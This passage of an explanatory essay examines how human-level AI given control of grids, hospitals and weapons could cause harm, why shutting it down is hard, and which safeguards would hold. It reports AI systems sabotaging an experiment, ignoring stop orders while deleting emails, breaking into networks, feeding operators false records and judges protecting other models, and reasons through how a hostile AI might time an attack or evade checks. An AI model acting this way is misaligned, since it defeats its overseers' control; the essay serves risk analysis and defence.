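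In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain under two laws. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes an April court order that gives Anthropic's refusal as the reason for one of the designations and records that the department had cancelled its contracts with the company.

The courts have split on the two designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

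The appeals court's majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation and cause it to fail. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argues that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for commanders. These concerns have some merit, because Gemini secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to in the summer's tests, and a model that did the same in battle could get soldiers killed.

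But commanders know about a restriction written into a contract and can plan around it. Hidden refusals, which come from a model's training, are the dangerous kind. An "any lawful use" clause changes what the company permits without changing how the model behaves.

The two sides agreed about the adviser's role. Amodei said in his statement that the department was already using Claude for intelligence analysis and planning operations, and presented this as a service to the country. The US military has since confirmed that it used AI tools in the conflict with Iran, and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. How much protection that gives depends on whether those people see any evidence that the AI did not select. A commander could get such evidence by having a few analysts read the original reports,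 without the AI's summary, and give a separate briefing.

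## Why would people hand over such control, and could they take it back?

People may give an AI control of a grid or a hospital, so it may not need to escape to gain that control. The US defense secretary wanted the newest models in military service within 30 days of their release, without any AI having tricked him into it. Taking control back could be much harder than giving it away, especially if the people who used to do the work have left.

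### Why people might let an AI loose

Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* lists five reasons why developers might set an AI free or even put it in charge of a large company: economic or competitive pressure, criminal or terrorist aims, a belief that freeing the AI is right, confidence that it is safe, and desperation. Sotala was mostly concerned with AIs that could threaten the whole world, but the same reasons could lead people to put a human-level AI in charge of one plant.

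Economic pressure is the reason with the most evidence in 2026. Lee (2026) writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are extending security monitoring to their plants. Lee runs Dragos, which sells industrial security, and so has a commercial interest in this warning. But the incentive is easy to see, because an AI that needs a person's approval for every action saves little on wages. A manager who has to cut costs will want to remove the approvals too.

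Criminals rarely control something like a power grid that they could hand over to an AI, but they can run a downloaded model without its developer's safeguards. Hackers used AI against American water systems in 2026, but they misused it as a tool and did not release it to pursue its own aims.

No company or government is publicly known to have freed an AI on ethical grounds, but a single employee might. For instance, an engineer who shared the moral objection that led Gemini to sabotage an experiment might quietly give such a model more access.

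According to Sotala, people can be confident that an AI is safe because they think it is too weak to do harm or because they trust its values. The testers whose models broke into real companies in 2026 were instead confident that the models had no internet access. President Trump seems confident that people can always switch an AI off. He said we "always have something to stop them", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Someone who believes this has less reason to worry about an AI's abilities or values before giving it control.

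Sotala's example of desperation is a person who would otherwise die soon. A government losing a war might likewise hand its air defenses to an AI it did not trust. There is little sign of such desperation in 2026, but a company could become desperate by relying on AI until it had too few staff to manage without it.

### The adviser nobody overrules

An AI can also gain control without any authority to act. Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a company, but has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by rejecting its advice. In one scenario, Google follows such an AI's advice and makes increasingly questionable decisions until the company is the dominant world power.

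A manager can have good reasons to obey an AI. Suppose the two have disagreed 100 times and the AI was right 95 times. If the manager had always overruled the AI, they would have made 95 mistakes and taken the blame for each, whereas if they had always deferred, they would have made five and could have blamed the AI. If the AI is honest, the company also benefits when the manager defers. But a deceptive AI could save its bad advice for the few decisions that mattered most to its own aims.

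The way AI systems present their answers makes this worse. They often answer fluently without mentioning uncertainty or explaining their reasoning, which can give users a false sense of certainty, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI agents promise a life free from friction* (2026). The evidence on professionals is less extreme than Sotala's case. The intensive care doctors in the sepsis experiment moved towards the AI's plan but often changed the dose. But they had no boss who would ask why they had ignored a system with a perfect record.

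### How dependence grows

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says AI is becoming essential to managing the American power grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. They have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws a similar lesson from the connections that let operators run equipment remotely but also gave attackers a way in.

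AI mostly makes forecasts and gives advice for power grids, but it can still become essential if a company no longer employs anyone who could make the forecasts.

Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. Skills could disappear before AI can replace them. Price (2026) warns in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* that employers or governments may let training and career paths collapse if they assume that permanent automation is imminent. There might then be too few people for work that society can't do without.

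The power company in the earlier example had ten field crews, which needed 30 hours to switch 300 substations back on by hand. If it loses one crew a year to retirement and trains no replacements, after five years it will have five crews and need 60 hours. Nobody would notice the difference on a normal day. If the company then wanted to rebuild its crews, it would have to train new ones, and some of the people who could have taught them would have retired.

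AI also depends on the infrastructure it helps to run, since it needs electricity, water for its data centres and a telephone or data network. After a large blackout, a grid company might need its AI to plan the restart but be unable to reach it because the network had lost power.

Pendleton and colleagues want AI in critical infrastructure to meet established standards for resilience, based on what operators learned from adding earlier technologies to critical systems. They address their recommendations to federal and state governments and to businesses. They urge action now, while companies are still building, because changing course later could be prohibitively expensive. Price proposes a reserve of critical workers. Either remedy would cost money every year, even when nothing went wrong, so a company with cheaper rivals is unlikely to pay for it unless a regulator makes the rivals pay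 too.

### Why nobody can simply pull the plug

A powerful AI system runs on many computers, often in several places, so there is no single plug to pull. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University, examine what American officials could do if an AI escaped its operators' control. They describe six steps of increasing severity, each of which can fail:

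| Step | Who can take it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Developer or the firm using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or people watch too carelessly |
| Disconnect the AI and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on other people's machines |
| Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised |
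| Force others to cut the site's internet connections | Internet and data centre companies | Officials miss one connection, or lack clear legal powers |
| Cut off the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | The site has backup power, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Officials might ignore the legal obstacles if civilisation were under threat, so Colgan and colleagues consider a middle-range scenario in which a moderately dangerous AI runs on machines that people can identify. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The licence gives the model's developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and creates new passwords for itself. It starts extorting money disguised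 as consulting fees. Meanwhile, it sends the firm false records, so the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong.

This scenario doesn't require superintelligence, and it shows why several steps in a shutdown could fail together. A capable AI could persuade or threaten the people who might order the shutdown, attack the computers that would carry it out, or convince everyone that there was no emergency. Colgan and colleagues point out that an AI working against its operators would try to cause all of these failures at once.

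They identify five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail today. Officials may struggle to find the machines. Because models are much cheaper to run than to train, the sites that could run an escaped AI are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have trained it. Backup power and legal and institutional uncertainties could also defeat the order.

Colgan and colleagues note that on-site power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by the body that sets North American grid standards, describes an evening in July 2024 when a damaged power line caused six brief voltage drops within 82 seconds. Data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched to their own supply, and most of that load did not return to the grid for hours. At such sites,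 batteries or flywheels take over instantly and last long enough for generators to start. Some sites automatically leave the grid after three disturbances in a minute and stay off until somebody reconnects them.

On 22 July 2026, after a line failed in Northern Virginia, data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts switched to backup power without warning. It was the largest such event that the regional grid operator, PJM, has recorded. Demand across its grid fell by nearly 4% and the frequency jumped, though operators restored the balance within nine minutes. So a sudden order to disconnect many data centres could leave their computers running on backup power and disrupt the power supply for everyone else.

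The data centres disconnected themselves in both events, so neither event shows how long a site could keep running if a government cut off its grid power and stopped its fuel deliveries. PJM (2026) has since proposed that data centres stay connected through brief disturbances. That would make the grid steadier, but data centres could still use their generators if someone deliberately cut them off.

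Officials may not know how much power a data centre can produce. In September 2026, New Jersey fined a data centre that powers Microsoft's Copilot $1 million after a drone revealed 62 secretly installed gas generators (Hale, 2026, *New Jersey hits data center powering Microsoft Copilot with $1m fine*). Hale also reports that two months earlier, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to run on backup generators during a heatwave, to leave more grid power for air conditioning. The same generators would keep a rogue AI running if its grid power were cut.

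If private firms refuse to act, Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic way to force a shutdown, and that cutting the grid supply is a weak backstop at best. A court could order a data centre's operator to switch off both the machines and the generators. But a court needs evidence and time, while OpenAI's agents roamed the internet unchecked for four days around the Hugging Face attack, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). Proposed laws would not necessarily make a shutdown faster. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would decide, what they would switch off and when that would be justified.

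The government may not want the machines turned off either. In June 2026 the Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit over the gas turbines at a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. The Defense Department called the site critical to national security and revealed that the military had used xAI's model Grok to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war, according to *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026). A judge deciding whether to shut down a data centre running a rogue AI would probably hear the same argument, though this case did not involve one.

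Even a quick order works only if the AI stays where it is. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to stop an agent that can move to other computers before anyone detects it and issues an order. An AI that runs a power station from a computer in the basement is much easier to stop, because the owner knows where it is. The problem then is what happens to the power station once the AI is off.

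### What stopping an AI would cost

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which people could regain control only by accepting extreme losses from those in which they could not regain it at all. A human-level AI in a hospital or a control room would usually belong in the first group. Its owner can switch it off, but doing so could leave patients without air or customers without electricity.

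Suppose a hospital suspects that the AI running its ventilators is hostile. Switching it off suddenly would cost two lives on average, while leaving a hostile AI in control would cost 50. The hospital should switch it off if

chance that the AI is hostile × 50 > 2

which means a chance above 4%. Now suppose the ventilators can fall back on simple controllers and the staff have practised the change, so that a shutdown costs only 0.1 lives on average. It is then worth switching the AI off if there is more than a 0.2% chance that it is hostile.

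A deceptive AI would therefore have to keep suspicion 20 times lower in the prepared hospital than in the unprepared one. In the unprepared hospital, staff would have good reason to leave the AI running even if they were only 97% sure it was safe.

Axios reports that OpenAI is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", in which an AI monitor would read AI agents' reasoning. This is sensible for a coding agent, since a false alarm wastes a few hours of work, but a false alarm that shut down an AI running ventilators could kill people unless something else took over at once. The replacement could be a weaker, well-tested AI or an ordinary program, but it should not be a copy of the model that people have just stopped trusting.

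### Which safeguards would hold?

Dangerous industries have long protected themselves against careless and dishonest staff, and most of their methods would also work against a human-level AI. But the design of these methods matters a lot, because some versions work only if the AI cooperates.

Limiting an AI's permissions is the easiest safeguard, provided that something other than the AI enforces the limits. Fortune (2026) describes how Summer Yue, who works at Meta on making AI agents behave, told an agent not to act without her approval. It began deleting her emails in bulk anyway and ignored repeated orders to stop, until she shut it down. Despite her instruction, the agent still had the power to delete emails. If her email system had required her password to delete anything, the agent's disobedience would have done no harm.

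A permission can also limit how fast an AI can act. If a grid's equipment accepts only one order to open a breaker every ten minutes, a hostile AI needs more than three hours to open 20, which gives people time to notice. This limit would not slow the protective relays in an emergency. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues for bounded autonomy of this general kind in critical infrastructure because AI trained to handle statistically predictable uncertainty struggles with crises in which one failure causes another. The limits would therefore be useful even if the AI were honest.

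Permissions don't always stop today's agents, which have found unexpected routes through networks and used passwords that nobody meant to give them. The program that enforces the limits should therefore run on separate hardware that the AI can't reach.

Independent sensors make it risky for an AI to report false readings. Suppose a plant has 100 gauges and the AI falsifies the readings of five. A worker who checks one randomly chosen gauge a day with a handheld meter has a 79% chance of finding a false reading within 30 days. The worker should choose the gauge by rolling dice, since an AI that planned the inspection route could keep the worker away from the false ones. The worker also needs to report to someone who will not simply ask the AI for an explanation.

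Interlocks work regardless of what anyone believes. The overdoses from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, show what can happen without them. But an interlock blocks only the dangers its designers thought of, and it works best where there is a safe state to fall back on. Switching off a radiation machine makes it safe, but a patient on a ventilator still needs air, so a ventilator's interlock has to start a simpler air source rather than just cut the power.

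Approval by separate people is more vulnerable, because an AI can try to persuade them. Two copies of a model do not count as two people, for reasons given earlier, and two humans don't help much if both read only the AI's summary. Approvers also need enough time to check each order. A supervisor who has to approve 400 orders in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each and will soon approve them by habit, whereas one who sees only the eight most dangerous can spend an hour on each. Approval works best for orders that can wait, such as changing a relay's settings, and worst in an emergency, which the AI may have caused.

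Keeping staff practised at running systems by hand does the most to make a shutdown tolerable. It limits the damage after every other safeguard has failed, and it works as well against a dishonest AI as against a broken one. It is also the safeguard companies are most likely to lose by accident, because they have to pay for it in every budget but see its value only in a crisis. A drill with the AI disconnected, as suggested earlier for power grids, is a better test if the staff don't choose the day.

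Permissions would probably fail against a superintelligence because it could find flaws in the software that enforced them, and human approval would fail because it could talk people into almost anything. Independent sensors would still give true readings, but the superintelligence might persuade staff that the sensors were faulty or do harm they did not measure. A mechanical interlock with no network connection would probably last longest, but a superintelligence could still get someone to remove it or choose a kind of harm it did not block. People could restore a single plant by running it manually, but a superintelligence would have little reason to act while people could still manage without it.

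### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act treats an AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its supplier must manage the risks, test its accuracy and security, and build in automatic logging. The people who oversee it must be able to override it and stop it safely with a stop button or similar procedure. The company that uses it must assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

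These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. AI systems already in use when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a grid company has some incentive to install its AI early.

The law may also miss the most important case, an AI that runs a whole power grid. Its preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, such as water pressure monitors. A company could therefore argue that an AI running the grid is not a safety component, although the Act's formal definition also covers components whose failure endangers people. The Act also exempts military AI.

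Where the Act applies, it covers several of the safeguards above, including logs, human oversight and a way to stop the system. But stopping the system safely depends on having something ready to replace it, so the overseers will need crews who can run the grid by hand.

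## How does the danger differ from that of a superintelligence?

The biggest difference is that a human-level AI would mostly do harm with access that people had given it, whereas a superintelligence could gain power that nobody meant it to have. Crews who can run a power grid by hand are good protection against a human-level AI, but they might be little use against a superintelligence, which could wait until the last of them had retired.

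### The classic argument

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for fearing a superintelligence. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and less interference, so an AI might seek these things whatever its ultimate goal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call this the problem of power-seeking.

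A superintelligence could do harm without hating anyone. The usual example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which uses up the things people need to live. The economics website Econlib (2016) quotes a version of the argument in which the AI also hides its aims until it is almost certain to succeed.

A weak AI has good reasons to cooperate, according to the Alignment Forum's page *Treacherous Turn*. Its operators could shut it down or change its goals, and trading with people may be the best way to achieve them. Those reasons disappear once the AI can resist shutdown and take things by force. Bostrom uses "treacherous turn" for the moment when an AI stops hiding its real goals. It would be waiting for what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for complete world domination.

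In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers train AIs instead of designing their aims, so nobody can reliably choose what a superintelligence will want. They add that people would have to get its aims right the first time, because a hostile superintelligence would not let them try again.

If a hostile superintelligence could pass safety tests as easily as a safe one, good behavior in those tests would be very weak evidence that it is safe. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a new AI is secretly hostile. If a hostile human-level AI gives itself away in one test out of five, and the tests are independent, it has only about a 1% chance of passing 20 of them. A human-level AI that passes all 20 then has about a 0.1% chance of being hostile. For a superintelligence, the chance would still be 10%. Today's models fall somewhere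 in between, because they sometimes recognize a test and behave differently in it.

### Dangerous without world domination

Sotala writes in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* that this argument sets the bar for danger too high. An AI that had only the abilities it needed to take over the world would be as frightening as one that was brilliant at everything. Sotala calls these abilities "crucial capabilities" and discusses three: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. Sotala says they could appear anywhere between today's specialised AI and a superintelligence. How good an AI must be at any of them depends on how good people's defenses are.

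An AI could also cause a catastrophe without taking over. Sotala therefore adds a lower threshold, the "major strategic advantage", which means being capable enough to threaten a global catastrophe that kills ten million people or more. He points out that anyone authorised to use a country's nuclear arsenal could start a world war without superhuman intelligence.

Of the three main cases, only weapons clearly reach that threshold. In the earlier example, one AI stopped the ventilators in 2,000 hospitals and left 8,000 patients without help, but the threshold of ten million is 1,250 times that number. A blackout could kill millions only if it lasted for months across a very large area. A nuclear war could kill far more than ten million people, but no country is known to have authorised an AI to start one, so an AI would most likely cause one by misleading the people who have that authority.

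A human-level AI might also act against people sooner than a superintelligence would. Suppose it has a 5% chance of success today and would have a 50% chance in a year if it were still running, but there is a 95% chance that its developer will replace it before then. Waiting gives it only a 2.5% chance overall, so it does better by acting now. Sotala describes a similar race between AIs, in which each acts early because another might act first. Most of these early attempts would fail, but some could do catastrophic damage before people contained them.

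A human-level AI's early failures would warn people of the danger, whereas the classic argument says a superintelligence would avoid giving such a warning. But the warning might come too late for the first victims. An AI trying to kill a patient on a ventilator would only need to keep people from intervening for about five minutes, and the Germanwings co-pilot needed only ten minutes to crash his plane.

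The table compares a human-level AI in critical control with a superintelligence as the classic argument describes it.

| | Human-level AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Source of power | Mostly access that people gave it | Mostly power it takes for itself |
| Chance of detection | Fair, if people have evidence it can't alter | Low, because it could anticipate their checks |
| Value of ordinary safeguards | High, if they don't rely on the AI | Low, except perhaps for a short time |
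| Room for recovery | Usually good, because people still control everything else | Possibly none |
| Worst outcome | Probably a nuclear war | Extinction or permanent loss of human control |

The right-hand column is much less certain, because nobody has ever observed a superintelligence. The columns also overlap. In Karnofsky's argument from numbers, human-level AIs take power through hundreds of millions of copies, and a company that would let a human-level AI run its grid would be unlikely to refuse a more capable one.

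### Could an AI kill everyone?

The think tank RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction, setting aside whether it would want to. Vermeer (2025), who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tested the claim that AI is not conclusively an extinction threat in any scenario they could describe.

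They considered three ways of doing it:

- **Nuclear weapons** would probably not be enough. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
- **Pathogens** were a plausible extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
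- **Climate change** of the ordinary kind would leave some habitable places, such as the poles. Industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to get hundreds of millions of tonnes of them made without international monitors stopping it.

Vermeer says an AI could not cause human extinction by accident. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all four of the following: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to get human help while hiding what it was doing, and a way to keep going after society collapsed.

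A human-level AI could aim to cause human extinction, because someone could give it that aim or its training could go badly wrong, but no model in the experiments and incidents described earlier showed any sign of having this aim. It could also control some of the physical systems if people connected it to them. But nine countries have nuclear weapons, and an AI that one government trusted with its arsenal would not control the other eight.

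Getting help in secret would be much harder. AI can already persuade people as well as champion debaters do, but a project on this scale might need a thousand helpers. If each had an independent 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that it stayed secret for a year would be about 0.004%. With 50 helpers, the chance would be about 61%. An AI could make exposure less likely by hiding the purpose from the helpers, but it would then have to keep many false stories consistent.

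The last requirement is probably the hardest to meet. AI needs people to supply its electricity, make its chips and repair its machines. A human-level AI could know how to do all this work, but it would need a great many capable robots to do it without people.

Critics of the study object that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to win. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of about nine million people, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could take its time deciding what to do with the survivors. The critics also say that people can't list the weapons available to something far smarter than they are.

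The point about control weakens RAND's reassurance about superintelligence, but Rotterdam is a poor model for a human-level AI. Germany already had an army in the Netherlands and could threaten to bomb more cities, whereas an AI in charge of a few power stations could not occupy a country. The occupation also ended after five years because other countries were still free to fight Germany. As long as an AI controls only part of the world, people elsewhere can help take that part back.

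The objection about unknown weapons also applies much less to human-level AI, because capable people could think of most of its plans too. RAND's study may therefore be a better guide to human-level AI than to the superintelligence that people usually fear.

Harm far short of extinction can still be enormous. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The experts estimated about a one-in-five chance that within five years AI will gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm, on a scale that could kill millions. This is not the chance that millions will die, because an AI could have the capabilities without anyone using them.

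### Degrees of lost control

Losing control of AI covers a range of scenarios, though people often talk about it as a single event. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sorts these scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm.

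One classification distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control causes the most severe and permanent harm possible, such as human extinction.

The break-in at Hugging Face was probably a deviation. A hostile AI that blacked out a region for weeks would cause a bounded loss of control, because the utility could eventually cut off the AI and restore power. Nuclear war does not fit the scheme well, because it could kill hundreds of millions of people and switching off the AI that had encouraged it would not recall the missiles, yet humanity would probably survive.

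Researchers disagree about how intelligent an AI has to be before people can lose control of it. Stix and colleagues found that some definitions of loss of control refer to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". They recommend concentrating on decisions people can make now about where to use an AI, what it can affect and what it may do without asking. They count critical infrastructure, the military and AI research among the highest-stakes uses.

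They also expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI has enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. Solving misalignment would not end this state, because an aligned system can still malfunction. They therefore consider it highly likely that society would eventually face a serious threat. A steady 1% chance each year adds up to about 63% over a century, but the yearly chance could change, and people could leave the state of vulnerability by taking back some of the access.

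### From catastrophe to permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask what would make a disaster permanent. They consider human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. In the last case, people might remain alive and even prosperous.

They agree with Sotala that an AI doesn't have to surpass people at everything to have serious consequences. Its effective power also depends on its autonomy, resources and authority, and on how it works with other systems. But they say this does not show that a moderately capable AI could cause any of the three permanent outcomes. Anyone who claims it could must explain why every safeguard would fail and why the survivors could never recover.

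Their formula separates the two routes to a permanent loss:

chance of permanent loss = (chance of catastrophe × chance that it becomes permanent) + chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate these chances, so this example of the formula uses invented numbers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and 1% of such catastrophes become permanent. The chance of a permanent catastrophe is then 0.05%. If there is also a 0.2% chance that people gradually hand over control and can never get it back, the total is 0.25%, and four-fifths of it comes from the gradual handover, which involves no disaster.

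The gradual route is the more plausible way for human-level AI to contribute to a permanent loss of control. A utility that retires its last field crew can regain control by training another. But if thousands of organisations let their skilled staff go and forgot how to train replacements, a more capable AI could later end up in control of systems that nobody else knew how to run.

### Where would things go wrong?

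Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks the greatest danger from human-level AI may be its effect on its successors. In a personal essay, *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* (2024), Hubinger expects most of the direct risk of a takeover to come from smarter models. But the root cause may lie earlier, at around human level, because that is when Hubinger expects AIs to start doing most AI safety research. If those AIs were misaligned, people could approve a dangerous successor based on untrustworthy research.

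AI companies have begun to hand over this kind of work. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). These figures cover all kinds of AI research, so they don't show how much safety research AIs now do.

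There is less evidence that models would misuse the role. Claude judges gave wrong verdicts to protect other models' ethical refusals, which is uncomfortably close to what Hubinger fears, but the researchers had told the judges how their answers would be used. Nobody has shown a model passing a hidden aim to its successor in this way.

If Hubinger is right, an AI company's own research department is one of the places where AI has critical control. The time margin there could be misleadingly long, because a false safety result does no harm on the day an AI produces it. People might have years to find the error but no reason to look for it. The company should therefore have people repeat the most important safety tests, using tools and records that neither the AI being tested nor a closely related model could have changed.

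### Limiting power instead of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the focus should be on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence. More capable AI could gain more power, which could lead to a loss of control. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent AI from gaining power as it becomes more capable, so they try to give it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining that power, with methods such as audits, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs.

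They doubt that an organisation would give a dangerous AI much power. It would try the AI on less important jobs first, and it would not let a robot run a factory if the robot had stolen paperclips when asked to fetch some quickly. This argument is strong for AI that is clumsy or takes orders too literally, but weaker for deceptive AI, which would behave well in the minor jobs to get the major one.

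Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, which no employer can do with a person, and use other AIs to look for signs of deception. The record in 2026 was mixed. Anthropic's monitor caught far more of the Mythos 5 break-in once it could no longer see the model's reasoning, so engineering can reduce the problem. But researchers discovered this only after the break-in.

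They also predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. The AI's success in raising more donations than professional canvassers seems to be evidence against this, but they had already dismissed tests of this kind because people often give to charity anyway and the sums are small. The simulator experiment with licensed operators, suggested earlier, would be a much fairer test.

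Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their essay leaves out military AI, which is its biggest gap. They expect the cost of accidents to discourage companies from giving AI too much control, and regulators to step in where it doesn't. Neither pressure restrains a defense department that wants new models in service within 30 days. Their argument therefore offers the most reassurance about power grids and hospitals, and little about weapons, where a human-level AI could do the most harm.

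Another critic, oliviahelens, argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the slow spread of AI's effects doesn't make it continuous with past inventions, and doubts that people can control it without technical breakthroughs. But even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about superintelligence, their advice holds up well for a human-level AI in one plant, because a mechanical interlock needs no breakthrough. If they are right, funding should go first to permissions, independent monitoring and the regulators of each industry.

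### Would human level last long enough to matter?

Some researchers expect AI to pass through human level quickly. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, consider whether AI that does AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Better AI would act as a larger and faster research workforce, which would build even better AI.

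Whether this speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that doubling their efficiency doubles the workforce. If r is 1.5, each doubling of total effort makes the workforce 2.8 times as large. The next doubling takes twice as much work as the last but only about 70% as much time (2 ÷ 2.8). If r is 0.8, the workforce becomes only 1.7 times as large, and the next doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

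Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, it would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

Several things could hinder an intelligence explosion. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the limited data suggest that software alone couldn't produce one if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Those runs can take three months or more, and some fields depend on slow experiments in the physical world. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor think a gradual increase in automation is more likely than a sudden leap.

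Human-level AI would still exist even after a very fast leap to superintelligence. A hospital that needs software to adjust its ventilators has no reason to pay for a superintelligence, so cheaper human-level systems could stay in use for decades. AI's abilities are also uneven, and Chan and colleagues note that it could surpass people in areas such as mathematics long before it does so in general.

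A short human-level stage would still change governments' priorities. Grids and hospitals replace their equipment slowly, so few of them might hand control to AI before much smarter systems arrived. Governments would then have more reason to watch the AI companies than the utilities, and little time to write rules once progress had sped up. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare, starting with standard reports on how much AI research the companies have automated.

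### When the priorities conflict

A simple comparison of expected deaths seems to favour working on superintelligence. Suppose a government can remove either a 10% chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people or a 0.1% chance of human extinction. Removing the accident risk would save 1,000 lives on average, while removing the extinction risk would save about eight million, even without counting future generations.

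Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the 0.1%. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the risk from an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The astronomers had years to measure the asteroid before it could arrive, but researchers may not have that long with AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that waiting for definitive evidence may itself carry risks.

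Some policies that reduce one danger increase the other. Keeping the most powerful models in a few well-guarded companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also leave more hospitals and utilities dependent on the same few models, so one flaw or hidden aim could affect them all. Making powerful models widely available would reduce that dependence, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it could unleash a superintelligence that nobody controls.

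They think compromise between these policies is unlikely to work, but that greater transparency helps in either case. For example, Chan and colleagues want reports from AI companies. A government could learn from these reports that progress was speeding up, and a utility could check whether a model had ever broken into someone else's computers before putting it in charge of its grid.
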